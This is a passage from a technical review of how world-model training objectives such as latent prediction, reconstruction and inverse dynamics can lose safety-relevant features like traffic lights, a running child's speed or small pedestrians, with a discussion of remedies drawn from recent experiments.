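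Another setting, the probability that an exogenous patch keeps its value at the next step, controls how predictable the patch is. At 0.5 each value is an independent coin toss, and at 1 the patch never changes. The patch determines the reward just as strictly at every probability, so a model that drops it at 0.5 can't be doing so because the patch is irrelevant to the reward.

Pendharkar compared six training objectives using the same encoder design. The first three are reconstruction, latent prediction, and latent prediction in which the predictor also receives the agent's action. Two more add a network that has to infer which action the agent took, a task known as inverse dynamics. Pendharkar uses one of these to represent methods that favour controllable features and the other to test how much the choice of actions matters. The sixth adds reward prediction to latent prediction. Each model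 trained on 20,000 transitions and had a latent state of 128 numbers. Pendharkar then tested whether a linear probe could read the patch from this state. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and Pendharkar counts the patch as retained at 0.75 or more.

| Objective (Pendharkar) | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
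| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction with actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with rewards | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the main result. The probe performed at chance on the latent prediction model but read the patch perfectly from the reconstruction model and the reward-trained variant. Reconstruction kept the patch in every condition, whether or not it was relevant, while the reward-trained variant kept it only where it was relevant. The figures are averages over three training runs from different random starting points.

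The evidence that the encoder dropped the patch is strong. A separate mutual information estimate using a small nonlinear network found none of the patch's 1 bit in the latent state after training with plain latent prediction. Encoders of the same design retained the patch when trained with other objectives, so the information was available to encode.

In a second artificial world, with images of 32 by 32 pixels, latent prediction retained the patch perfectly when it never changed. When the patch was as random as a coin toss, accuracy fell to 0.61 and varied a lot between runs. Reconstruction scored 1.00 in both cases. Over a short time step, a real traffic light is much closer to the patch that never changed.

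### Neither collapse nor a shortage of room

A probe also fails if the whole latent state has collapsed, in which case the result would reveal nothing about the patch in particular. To rule this out, Pendharkar measured the effective rank of the latent states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The calculation takes the singular values of a matrix of latent states, which measure the variation along each direction, and divides each one by their sum to get shares $p_i$. Then

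$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 1 if the latent states vary along a single direction and 128 if they vary equally along all 128. The models that dropped the patch had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so their latent states were varied but lacked this one feature. In a third world, a simple grid, the effective rank was only about 3. The reconstruction model retained the patch there with an effective rank of 3.30, so a low rank didn't prevent a model from encoding it. *AVL-JEPA* describes a related selective loss, in which a latent state keeps plenty of visual information but loses information about the physical consequences of actions.

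Enlarging the latent state didn't help much either. Pendharkar increased it from 16 numbers to 1,024, about seven for every pixel in the image, and the probe's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56.

This happens because the loss is lower when the encoder represents the stripes instead of the patch. Suppose the encoder uses one latent number for the patch, writing $+1$ for one value and $-1$ for the other. If the next value is a coin toss, the best forecast is 0, and the squared error is always 1. If the encoder uses that number for some function of the stripes instead, the error can be close to zero. The regulariser in these models mainly constrains variances and covariances, and several different functions of the same stripes can satisfy those constraints. The effective rank suggests that the encoder learned such functions. Four sets of stripes need only eight numbers to describe them (a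 sine and a cosine for each), yet the latent states varied in about 40 directions.

### Objectives built around the agent's actions

The first two columns of the table complicate the explanation. In the introduction, Pendharkar treats a controllable, relevant feature as one that every objective keeps, but latent prediction scored 0.51 on it. This makes sense for the plain version, because a predictor that doesn't receive the random actions can't forecast a patch that flips with them. But the version that received the actions had enough information to forecast the patch and still dropped it.

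Unpredictability can't explain why the encoder fails to represent the patch. A plausible cause is that the patch is hard to learn, because its next value depends on the combination of its current value and the action. The predictor can't use the action until the encoder represents the patch, and learning the stripes is an easier way to lower the error. If this explanation is right, training can also drop hazards that are predictable in principle.

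Inverse dynamics scored 1.00 on the exogenous, relevant patch when the recorded actions were mostly correct responses to it, compared with 0.52 when the actions were random. The higher score is encouraging because the first condition resembles recordings of human driving, where people usually brake at red lights. However, in Pendharkar's images the action has no effect on the stripes or on an exogenous patch, so the patch is the only clue to the action. In two consecutive frames from a car, braking is visible in the motion of the scene, so a network that can infer braking from that motion doesn't have to encode the light.

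*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows the same weakness in an earlier experiment, using a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions from the game. The paddle's motion reveals the action and the agent cannot control the fruit, so an encoder trained with inverse dynamics represented the fruit's position poorly. Agents that relied on this encoder learned more slowly and scored lower. Rakelly and colleagues compare this to a car that runs a red light because its latent state doesn't include the light's colour.

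They also prove that ideal forward prediction, with actions included, retains enough information for the best policy under any reward that depends only on the state of the environment. Any signal that affects future reward must then do so by affecting future states, so it helps a model forecast them. The proof doesn't cover Pendharkar's experiments, where reward depends on whether the action matches the patch, and the match leaves no trace in later images. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation, and the dropped controllable patch suggests that training may not achieve it.

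Some designs go further and deliberately set aside whatever the agent can't control. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits a latent state of 192 numbers into 128 for what the agent can control and 64 for everything else, and plans using only the 128. With two coloured rectangles added as distractions to the images of a block-pushing task, LeWorldModel succeeded in 1% of trials and the split model in 87%. But the design treats everything uncontrollable as irrelevant, and a car can't control a traffic light but must respond to it. If a car used this design, the encoder could keep the light's colour in the 64 numbers, where the planner would never use it.

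### A light with visible effects

Levy and colleagues tested predictive closure, their theory that latent prediction selects the set of features with the most information about its own future. They trained models on collages of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The latent state had only three numbers, so it could not hold everything in even these simple scenes.

One collage contains two photographs and a small light that is red or green at random in every frame. At each step, the simulation replaces one photograph. With probability $q$ the light's current colour determines which one, and otherwise the choice is a coin toss. Each photograph is replaced half the time whatever $q$ is, and the light's next colour is always unpredictable. Raising $q$ only makes the current colour a better predictor of which photograph will be replaced.

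As $q$ increased, a small nonlinear probe read the light's colour from the latent state more accurately, even though the light's own future remained exactly as random. A theory that ranks features by their own predictability doesn't explain this. The effect was weaker under stronger regularisation but went in the same direction at all three strengths tested. To check that the model had learned to forecast, Levy and colleagues compared its predictions with the real next frame and with one the rules didn't allow. At $q = 1$ the prediction was closer to the real frame 77% of the time, against 50% by chance.

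A moderate influence on the scene provides surprisingly little information. The light has probability $(1+q)/2$ of correctly indicating which photograph will go, which supplies 1 bit at $q = 1$ but only 0.19 bits at $q = 0.5$ and 0.05 bits at $q = 0.25$. This effect therefore gives little protection to a hazard signal that only slightly shifts the odds of what happens next.

A second experiment used two pairs of photographs. Within each pair, one photograph could be copied into the other's position at the next step. Levy and colleagues raised the probability of one such copy in the second pair from 0.6 to 1 and changed nothing else. Probes then detected the second pair's photographs better and the first pair's worse, although the first pair was exactly as predictable as before. In all three training runs, the change reversed which pair was better represented.

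Levy and colleagues point out that adding sensors for an unrelated but highly predictable process can displace features from the latent state. A car's model might therefore stop representing traffic lights after an unrelated upgrade. A sensible precaution for engineers who modify a working system is to repeat the probes for every important feature after each retraining, including features that nobody meant to change.

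Belonging to a large predictable group can also make photographs less well represented. When the second group grew from 2 photographs to 16, with the same average copying probability, probes detected its members less well. At 16, the smaller group, a pair, was better represented in all three runs. With weaker regularisation, that reversal appeared in only one of three runs, so the exact point where one group overtakes the other is uncertain. The second group's images also became smaller as their number grew, which may have made them harder to encode.

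### Steering a model toward a feature

If a model keeps or drops features in sets, engineers may be able to protect one feature by training the model on another. Levy and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the model for reconstructing a coarse version of one photograph in the second pair. At the term's highest weight, the other photograph in that pair became almost as easy to detect as the first, even though the model never had to reconstruct it, while the competing pair became harder to detect. In a car, training an extra output to predict whether cyclists will ride or stop might also help the model retain the traffic light, which would be useful when engineers have labels for the cyclists but not for the lights. Each setting had only one training run, although the pattern also appeared at two other regularisation strengths.

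Levy and colleagues also tried giving the photograph directly to the predictor, as engineers do with actions. This strengthened the photograph's partner when copying between the two was frequent (a probability of 0.75 or more) but weakened it at 0.60. In the other pair, one photograph became easier to detect and the other generally became harder, which the theory doesn't explain. Reconstructing a related feature therefore seems to have more predictable effects, but either method could harm a feature that an engineer hasn't thought to check.

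### Does the hazard show up in the next frame?

Pendharkar's patch and the light in the collage are both random, like coin tosses, so storing either one adds 1 bit of uncertainty about the next latent state. Only the light can offset this, by removing up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the photographs. At $q = 0$ the light has no influence either, and the theory then predicts that the model will drop it, as Pendharkar's models dropped the patch. The two studies are therefore consistent.

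A hazard signal is useful for prediction only if it changes something visible within the model's time step. With a half-second step, a brake light on the car ahead usually does, because the gap starts to close. The latent state must also already represent whatever changes. If it doesn't represent the distance to the car ahead, the brake light isn't useful for predicting that distance.

A model can also retain a signal because it lasts until the next frame. Suppose a cyclist looks over one shoulder for half a second and pulls out two seconds later. With a time step of a tenth of a second, the glance will probably still be visible in the next frame, so encoding it helps predict that frame. With a two-second step, the glance helps predict the cyclist's movement. With a one-second step, the glance is over by the next frame and the cyclist hasn't moved yet, so encoding it does little to improve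 the prediction. In this case a shorter or longer time step would help, and training on several forecast distances at once might too.

Neither study can establish how often this problem arises on real roads, and Pendharkar explicitly makes no claim about how common such signals are in natural data. Pendharkar's images are entirely synthetic. The photographs in the collages are real, but their order follows invented rules. A model with a latent state of three numbers must also discard much more information than one with 192, and three training runs can reveal large effects but not rare failures. Signals with no visible consequences are probably unusual in traffic, where most things that matter to a driver also affect someone else. Signals with weak or delayed consequences are likely to be much more common, and neither study tested how a large model trained on natural video handles them.

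### Reward labels when harm is rare

Pendharkar's remedy needed few labels. With reward labels on only 2% of transitions, the probe's accuracy reached 0.77, just above the threshold for counting the patch as retained. That error rate, almost one in four, would still be unacceptable for a traffic light. With labels on 5% of transitions, the accuracy was 1.00.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) tried a related approach at a larger scale, with modest gains. It started from a world model with 350 million parameters and divided the latent state into four groups, according to whether features were controllable and whether they helped predict reward. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the average score on ten familiar tasks rose from 0.175 to 0.199. In new environments, neither version did meaningfully better than random. The encoder had been trained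 by reconstruction, so the experiment doesn't test whether rewards can make an encoder keep a feature that latent prediction would drop.

The 2% figure doesn't apply to harm on the road. In Pendharkar's experiment, 2% of 20,000 transitions gave 400 labels, and because the actions were random, about 200 of them recorded a failure. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts the distance per fatality at about 100 million miles for a system as safe as a human driver. Collecting 200 fatal outcomes at that rate would take about 20 billion miles. Labelling a random 2% of the miles would mostly produce labels that record no harm.

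An engineer can raise the penalty for rare failures. If harm occurs in one frame in a million, a penalty of 1,000 instead of 1 makes the squared error of ignoring it a million times larger, which offsets its rarity on average. But with 128 frames in a training batch, a harmful frame appears only about once in 7,800 batches, so the model would train for long stretches with no signal and then receive one very large correction. Pendharkar's models trained for only 4,000 batches.

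Liu and Feng analyse this problem through the variance of the gradient, the quantity that training uses to adjust the network. Suppose ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, but its individual contributions are as large as those of critical events. If critical events make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, ignoring the ordinary frames reduces the variance by a factor of at least $1/\rho$, or a million when $\rho$ is one in a million. However, it is difficult to decide which events are critical. Liu and Feng argue that crashes aren't enough and that training also needs near misses.

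A reward predictor may learn to ignore rare rewards even when it trains on more examples of them. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that the reward predictor in DreamerV3, a widely used world-model system, missed many rare rewards. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at a single moment and the model predicts it one step late. The model is wrong by 1 at both steps, so its total squared error is 2. Predicting no reward at all gives an error of only 1. Sampling sequences with rewards half the time during training helped, but less than spreading each reward over neighbouring time steps, which reduces the error from a slightly mistimed prediction.

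Smoothing the reward over time seems promising for driving because it also attaches part of the label to the frames before a crash, when a warning is still useful. But it doesn't reliably improve performance. In the survival game Crafter, two of the three smoothing methods improved reward prediction yet lowered the agent's score. Lee and colleagues think false alarms may be the cause. When *SLOPE* (2026) added smoothing to a different system for a hard robotic task, performance did not improve significantly.

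The timing of the reward also matters. Pendharkar's agent receives the reward at the same step as the patch that determines it. A car approaching a red light from 50 metres away hasn't yet come to any harm, so its immediate reward may be the same as at a green light. Rakelly and colleagues prove that adding immediate reward prediction to inverse dynamics still isn't enough in general, because two states can have the same reward now but need different actions. The car's training signal would have to include the later consequences of driving on.

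The labels must also influence what the encoder keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs: a safety classifier on a frozen latent state, safety labels in the world model's own training loss, and a separate encoder trained on safety labels. A classifier on a frozen latent state can't recover a feature that the encoder dropped. The same limit applies to Pendharkar's suggestion of a small reward-trained adapter on a frozen JEPA encoder.

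Using near misses and direct labels of dangerous objects to learn about rare hazards seems more practical than waiting for crashes, but both sources have gaps. For example, a log of sudden braking would capture a mattress in the road that the driver noticed just in time, but not one that the car happened to miss while the driver was looking elsewhere.

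## Experiments on fast objects and speed

Experiments since 2022 have found that latent prediction can lose moving objects even when they follow simple rules, because the encoder fills the latent state with things that barely change. A child running toward the road is much easier to forecast than the random patch in Pendharkar's images, since the child will probably keep going in the same direction at about the same speed over the next half second. The encoder may still lose the child, or keep the child's position but have no information about the child's speed.

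Suppose a child is 2 metres from the path of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If the child is standing still, the car can pass. If the child is running towards the path at 3 metres a second, they will reach it in about 0.7 seconds, in which time the car travels 9 metres. The right action depends on the child's speed, even though the child's position is the same in both cases.

### A moving dot on a fixed background

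Sobal and colleagues (2022) first clearly demonstrated this bias toward slow features in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They generated a million short videos of a blurred dot moving around a square. The predictor received the dot's displacement at every step, so the next position could be computed from the current one. They added a background of random pixels or photographs, which either changed in every frame or stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos.

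Latent prediction located the dot at least as well as reconstruction did when the background changed, but it failed when the background was fixed. Sobal and colleagues had tried 100 combinations of training settings for each type and level of noise.

This failure can minimise the loss. Suppose the encoder copies 512 of the background's random pixel values into its 512 latent numbers and ignores the dot. The background is the same in the next frame, so the predictor can repeat its input with zero error. One of the regularisers that Sobal and colleagues tested requires each latent number to vary across the videos in a batch without correlating with the others. Random pixels meet both requirements. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the latent state contains nothing about the dot. Unlike in ordinary collapse, the latent state differs between videos, but it stays constant within each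 one.

In a second test, each video had three dots in separate colour channels. One moved according to the known actions, one moved unpredictably and one stayed still. With that regulariser, the average error in locating the stationary dot was 0.07 on a square with sides of length 1. Training made the controlled dot harder to locate, raising the error from 0.24 for an untrained model to 0.28. Always guessing the centre gave an error of 0.30. The probe read the encoder's output only for the first of the 17 frames and the predictor's forecasts for the rest, so we can't tell from this error whether the encoder dropped the dot or the predictor forecast its position wrongly.

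Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dash-cam video might learn cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of traffic. Clouds hardly move between frames, so they count as slow over a short time step, even though they are hard to forecast an hour ahead. Levy and colleagues describe an experiment by Enigma Team (2026) in which even a small fixed pattern took up most of the latent state. Dirt on a car's lens could plausibly have a similar effect. Sobal and colleagues tested only artificial dots, so the dash-cam example remains a hypothesis.

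### Why spreading out the latent states is not enough

An encoder that copies the background gets zero loss, but one that follows a perfectly predictable dot could also achieve a low loss. In an appendix to *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) work out what the loss can and can't rule out.

They first prove that no regulariser that depends only on the overall distribution of latent states can exclude the failure. If the background varies continuously from video to video, some function maps backgrounds onto whatever distribution the regulariser requires, including a Gaussian. An encoder that computes this function keeps the latent state constant within each video, the predictor repeats that state, and both terms of the loss reach their minimum. The proof covers variance and covariance penalties as well as the Gaussian regulariser in LeWorldModel.

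Their second result concerns the lowest prediction error $\mathcal{E}$ that any predictor can reach with a given encoder. If $s_t$ is the complete state of the world, $a_t$ the action and $z_{t+1}$ the next latent state, then

$$\mathcal{E} \ge \mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The right-hand side is the variation in the next latent state that would remain even with complete information about the present. The error can reach zero only if the current latent state and the action fully determine the next latent state. This is true of a fixed background and of an object that moves by exact rules under known actions. A running child might stumble or stop, so encoding the child adds error that encoding the background does not.

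The objective therefore favors the background over the child. It treats the background and Sobal's perfectly predictable dot equally, so the outcome there depends on which solution training happens to find.

In practice, models often learned to encode the background. Zhang, Terver and colleagues trained models on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change with every episode. In all fifteen runs that used only latent prediction and a Gaussian regulariser, the predictor hardly responded to the robot's actions. In the longest runs, changes within an episode accounted for at most 1.6% of the variation in the latent states. Simulated tasks with the same background in every episode didn't have this problem, because such a background can't supply the variation that the regulariser requires.

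Driving data fall between the two. The weather, the light and the state of the lens differ between drives but barely change within a short clip. But the street moves through the image, so it should be less useful as a shortcut than a fixed room.

Preventing the failure requires a training signal that depends on how latent states change over time. One option is to train the model to infer the robot's action from two consecutive latent states, which is impossible if they are identical. On a planning score where doing nothing earns 0%, DROID models trained this way reached about 31%. Rewarding any change between frames also kept the latent states from freezing, but none of those models planned clearly better than doing nothing. In the three-dot test, action inference preserved the controlled dot but lost the stationary one, the same weakness Rakelly and colleagues found in their fruit-catching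 game.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found a remedy that needs no actions. They studied contrastive training, which requires each forecast to be closer to the actual next latent state than to a set of decoys. The decoys usually come from other videos, so the fixed background is enough to identify the right answer. They instead took decoys from other moments in the same video, where the background is identical. Probes could then recover a dot's position and the angle of a real, filmed pendulum about as well as encoders trained directly on those quantities. The encoders and the data stayed the same, so the original failure came from the objective.

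This remedy still works poorly when noise changes over roughly the length of a video, and it requires each video to cover a representative range of the motion. For example, a clip in which nobody steps off the kerb does not train the encoder to represent a child who does.

Sobal and colleagues also suggested stacking models that work at different speeds, the main subject of *H-JEPA*. Each level of its hierarchy predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. In a simulated maze, the upper levels kept information about a four-legged robot's position but lost much of the information about its leg pose, and a three-level model raised planning success from 18% to 73%. In another task, the upper levels lost information about a distractor that occasionally jumped to a random place.

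Discarding the distractor was harmless because the agent didn't have to avoid it, but a car does have to avoid a child in the road. The lower-level planner in this design scores its plans by converting their predicted results into the latent space of the level above. If only the lower level encodes the child, the child doesn't affect the score, so the information is kept but not used. A car with this design would need a separate hazard check at the lower level.

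### The scoreboard and the ball

The fixed background in Sobal's videos contained hundreds of independent values, more than enough to fill the latent state. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in simple games where the latent state had plenty of room, with 192 numbers to represent only six to eight state variables per game, not counting velocities.

Karmann and colleagues' version of Pong has a fast ball, two bats that the agent controls and a scoreboard that changes only when a player scores. In Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus, and in Golf, touching a moving bar ends the game. They trained each model on 10 million four-frame episodes and then trained powerful nonlinear probes on the encoder's output. An error of 0 means the probe recovers a feature exactly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than guessing the feature's average.

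| Model | Pong: ball | Pong: bats | Pong: score | Dino: cactus | Golf: bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| LeWorldModel, standard settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.769 | 1.002 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.990 | 1.001 |
| LeWorldModel, regularised across videos and time, tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.650 | 0.317 |
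| Model that infers actions | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.434 | 1.000 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.095 |

In Pong, LeWorldModel with standard settings encoded the score almost perfectly but not the ball. A probe could locate the ball fairly well from the output of an untrained encoder with random weights, so training removed information that had been available at the start. Because the probes were powerful and read the encoder's output directly, their failure to find the ball after training is strong evidence that the encoder had discarded it. The model that infers actions kept only the bats, which are the only things the actions move.

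In Dino, the error for the dinosaur's own position fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then climbed back to 1.0 by step 20,000 and stayed there. The training loss curve looked normal, so an engineer who watched only that curve would have missed the change.

The model lost the ball entirely in Pong largely because of its settings, and tuning fixed most of the problem. Karmann and colleagues tried ten weights for the regulariser. The best was 100, more than a thousand times the standard 0.09, and it reduced the ball's error to 0.163. Tuning a version that also compares latent states across time reduced the error to 0.012.

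The same search didn't produce a model that encoded the cactus or the bars, the hazards in the other two games. Another variant, which regularised only along the time dimension, encoded the cactus but lost the sky and the clouds, and it failed in Golf. Regularising across time is also not a general fix, because the fifteen DROID runs did so too and their latent states still froze.

Karmann and colleagues' tuning also required labels for every feature, because they chose the best settings by measuring how well probes recovered each one. To tune a driving model this way, someone would have to know in advance that children matter and label them in the test images.

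The remedy in MotionJEPA starts by subtracting each frame from the next. If the camera is still, everything that stays the same cancels out. A second encoder turns this difference image into its own latent state, $d_t$, and a small network $h$ has to predict $d_t$ from the two ordinary latent states. With $x_t$ as the frame at time $t$ and $z_t$ as its latent state, the added term is

$$\| h(z_t,z_{t+1}) - d_t \|^2, \qquad d_t = f_{\text{diff}}(x_{t+1}-x_t).$$

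If the latent states omit the ball, $h$ has no information about the ball's movement and the error rises. A regulariser on $d_t$ stops the second encoder from making the task trivial by outputting a constant. The method needs no action labels or pixel reconstruction, and it needs the extra networks only during training. With the same settings in all three games, it kept every feature's error below 0.1.

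MotionJEPA also helped with planning. Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of four standard control tasks with a different piece of a wood-texture image in each episode. LeWorldModel succeeded in 20% of 25-step trials on average, compared with 77% for a version that infers actions and 82% for MotionJEPA. Combining MotionJEPA with action inference raised the figure to 86%.

This is less certain to work in a car. When the camera moves, almost everything in the image changes between frames, so subtracting one frame from another no longer isolates a running child. Falling leaves and rain would also appear in the difference image, so the added term would reward encoding them too.

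### A failure that speed does not explain

Slow features can't be the whole explanation, because a model may keep one moving object and lose another. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a game with two balls. The white ball moves on its own and bounces off the walls, while the red one moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

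Zhu and colleagues compared the distance between the latent states of two images with how far each ball had moved between them. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and about zero for the red one. The planner, which scores plans by latent distance, succeeded in only 1.1% of trials. Zhu and colleagues call this failure physical representation laziness: the latent states vary enough to satisfy the regulariser but don't reflect physical facts that the task depends on. Switching to a newer regulariser didn't solve the problem.

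Success rose to 92.4% when the model had an extra output during training, a small network that had to recover each ball's position and size from the latent state. LeCun's position paper recommended this kind of output for quantities that engineers already know to be relevant. It needs labels, which the simulator provided here. The gain was only 2 to 5 percentage points on four standard tasks where LeWorldModel already worked.

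A near-zero correlation means that latent distance doesn't track the red ball, but the model may still encode the ball's position, and a probe might find it. In a robot-arm task called Reacher, LeWorldModel's correlation on the same measure was only 0.01, yet planning succeeded in 85% of trials. Zhu and colleagues also used the standard regulariser weight of 0.09, which failed in Pong, so better tuning might recover some of the loss.

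### Why one still frame cannot carry speed

Even a perfect record of every object's position can leave out how fast the objects are moving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, give a two-line argument for this. A simulator without motion blur draws each image from the current positions $q_t$ alone, so $x_t = g(q_t)$. An encoder $f$ that receives one image at a time then produces

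$$z_t = f(x_t) = f(g(q_t)),$$

which depends only on position. If the same positions can occur at different speeds, nothing computed from $z_t$ can recover the speed. This holds for an encoder of any size and any training objective, so the cause is the single-frame input, and tuning can't remove it.

A predictor that minimises squared error and receives only $z_t$ and the action will output the average of the possible next latent states. If half the children at a certain spot stand still and half run into the road, its forecast falls between the two outcomes and may match neither.

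A goal image has the same limitation. If the goal is a picture of the car at the stop line, stopping at the line and crossing it at full speed can get the same score.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the released LeWorldModel checkpoints for four tasks. Linear probes recovered positions with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.98, but their $R^2$ for velocity was never above zero, even when they received three consecutive latent states.

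The argument doesn't explain the three-frame result, since subtracting one position from the next gives an estimate of speed. One possible explanation is that the position estimates are too imprecise. With an $R^2$ of 0.95, the typical error is 22% of the spread in positions, which could easily exceed the distance an object moves between frames.

A second test used pairs of simulations that started from identical positions with opposite velocities, so their first frames matched pixel for pixel. Each model forecast what would happen without further action, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues divided the separation between its two forecasts by the true separation. A ratio of 1 is correct, and 0 means the model made the same forecast for both.

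Predictors that received a single frame scored exactly 0 in every environment tested. With three frames, small models scored 0.89 for a freely moving ball and 1.12 for a pendulum, but only 0.21 for a cart with a pole hinged to it. Giving predictors a few frames therefore removes much of the problem in simple cases.

LeWorldModel's released predictor already receives three frames, yet it scored only 0.009 on the block-pushing task. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the test required it to predict motion largely absent from its training data. The released task has such heavy damping that objects barely slide, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the model with the damping switched off.

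The paper's remedy splits the latent state into a pose code, computed from one frame, and a motion code, computed from the differences between successive pose codes. The predictor has to forecast both. If the frames are identical, the motion code is exactly zero by construction. In tasks that required stopping at a goal, with replanning along the way, a model with this design finished 23% to 64% closer to the goal than one with a single-frame predictor.

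Its advantage over a model with three frames of history was much less consistent. It succeeded more often with the cart (20% against 11%) but less often with the pendulum (27% against 41%), and the two were about equal with the ball. On the block-pushing task, no model moved the block far enough for a useful comparison. These results support giving the predictor some history more strongly than they support this particular split. The single-frame argument also doesn't apply to systems such as DreamerV3, whose latent state retains information from earlier frames.

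A real photograph of a child contains more clues about speed than the simulated images did. A long stride or a forward lean suggests running, and a slow shutter slightly blurs a moving child. But these clues are imprecise, and a child on a scooter can look much the same whether rolling or standing still.

Comparing frames is more reliable if the images have high enough resolution. At a distance of 30 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 60 metres. In an image 224 pixels wide, a child running across the view at 3 metres a second moves about one pixel in a tenth of a second. Three such frames would give at best a rough estimate of the child's speed. A car therefore needs higher-resolution images or a longer history of frames to tell a running child from a standing one in time to brake.

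## Comparisons with models that predict every pixel

A model trained by reconstruction can't make its task easier by leaving a running child out of the latent state, because its target is the camera image, which includes the child. In Pendharkar's experiments, reconstruction also kept the random patch that latent prediction lost. But that patch filled 9 of 144 pixels, about 6% of the image, and people on a road usually take up much less of the frame.

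### What a missing pedestrian costs

Take a frame of 512 by 320 pixels in which a pedestrian is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall. The pedestrian's share of the image is

$$\frac{20\times 50}{512\times 320}=\frac{1{,}000}{163{,}840}\approx 0.6\%.$$

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the pedestrian differs from the road behind by 0.3. A model that predicts empty road instead has a squared error of 0.09 on those pixels, which adds about 0.00055 to the average over the frame. An error of 0.023 on every pixel, or 6 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, adds about the same amount. Correcting this slight error in shade across the whole frame therefore reduces the average as much as including the pedestrian does. If the model predicts a blurred pedestrian, with pixels that are off by 0.1, the squared error on those pixels is only a ninth of what it is when the pedestrian is missing.

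The details that reveal intent are even smaller. This pedestrian's head is about 7 pixels across and covers about 0.03% of the frame, and only some of those pixels change when the pedestrian turns toward the car. At twice the distance, each of these areas is a quarter as large.

The model may still learn to predict the pedestrian despite the pedestrian's small share of the loss, because a network with spare capacity can lower its error by learning to predict small objects after large ones. But leaves and rain can use up much of that capacity first. Engineers can weight the loss toward road users, although this pedestrian's pixels would need a weight of about 160 to count as much as the rest of the frame.

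Weighting can't help with events that aren't in the data, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set. Reconstruction may have an advantage here, because an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input) that can copy edges and colours in general might reproduce a mattress unlike anything in its training images. But the predictor would still have no examples of how a mattress behaves.

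### Small objects that vanish

In practice, small objects do disappear from reconstructions. The decoded image is missing an object the task depends on but otherwise looks right, a failure researchers call object vanishing.

DreamerV2 is an agent that trains its encoder, predictor and image decoder together. *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (Seo, Hafner and colleagues, 2022) reports that it succeeded less than 20% of the time in a simulated task where a robot arm has to reach a target. Seo and colleagues found that DreamerV2 failed to capture the target's position. Their own system, Masked World Models, succeeded more than 80% of the time.

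The main difference between the two systems is that Masked World Models trains its representation and predictor separately. An autoencoder passes each image through a few convolutional layers, hides 75% of the resulting features and rebuilds the whole image from the rest. The predictor then learns to predict the autoencoder's features without altering the autoencoder. Both systems reconstruct pixels and learn to predict reward, so neither task explains the gap between them.

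The autoencoder hides convolutional features rather than squares of the image, because one square could contain an entire small object and leave nothing to rebuild it from. Convolutional layers mix neighbouring pixels, so traces of the object survive in nearby features. Across 50 manipulation tasks, the system succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for DreamerV2. The diagnosis of the missing target relies on pictures decoded from the models' predictions, which are weaker evidence than a probe of the encoder because the predictor or the decoder could have lost the target instead.

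In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) point out that small objects also contribute little to the losses of reconstruction-free methods. They keep the pixel loss but change the target image, using a mask to black out everything except the objects that matter for the task. Black is trivial to reproduce, so nearly all the remaining error comes from those objects. With exact masks from a simulator, agents trained in front of distracting backgrounds did as well as agents trained without distractions. When no simulator was available, a segmentation model fine-tuned on one to ten labelled examples supplied approximate masks.

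However, someone has to decide in advance what the masks will cover. If they covered cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, a mattress in the road would be black in the target image, and training would not reward the model for encoding it.

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argues that many world models may lose visual details that matter for decisions because they compress each frame into a set of discrete codes. The paper's agent, DIAMOND, learns inside a diffusion model, which generates each frame by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. On Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game, DIAMOND's mean score was 1.46, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. That was a record at the time for agents trained entirely inside a world model.

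The argument is plausible for any game in which a few pixels distinguish a prize from an enemy, and for a junction where ten pixels show whether the traffic light is red or green. But the record is a comparison of whole systems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from visual detail. Diffusion models also normally train on an error averaged over the image, so a small pedestrian still has little effect on that error.

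### Reconstructing only part of the image

Two world-model agents from 2026 keep the pixel loss but learn where to apply it, without needing masks. Both build on DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2.
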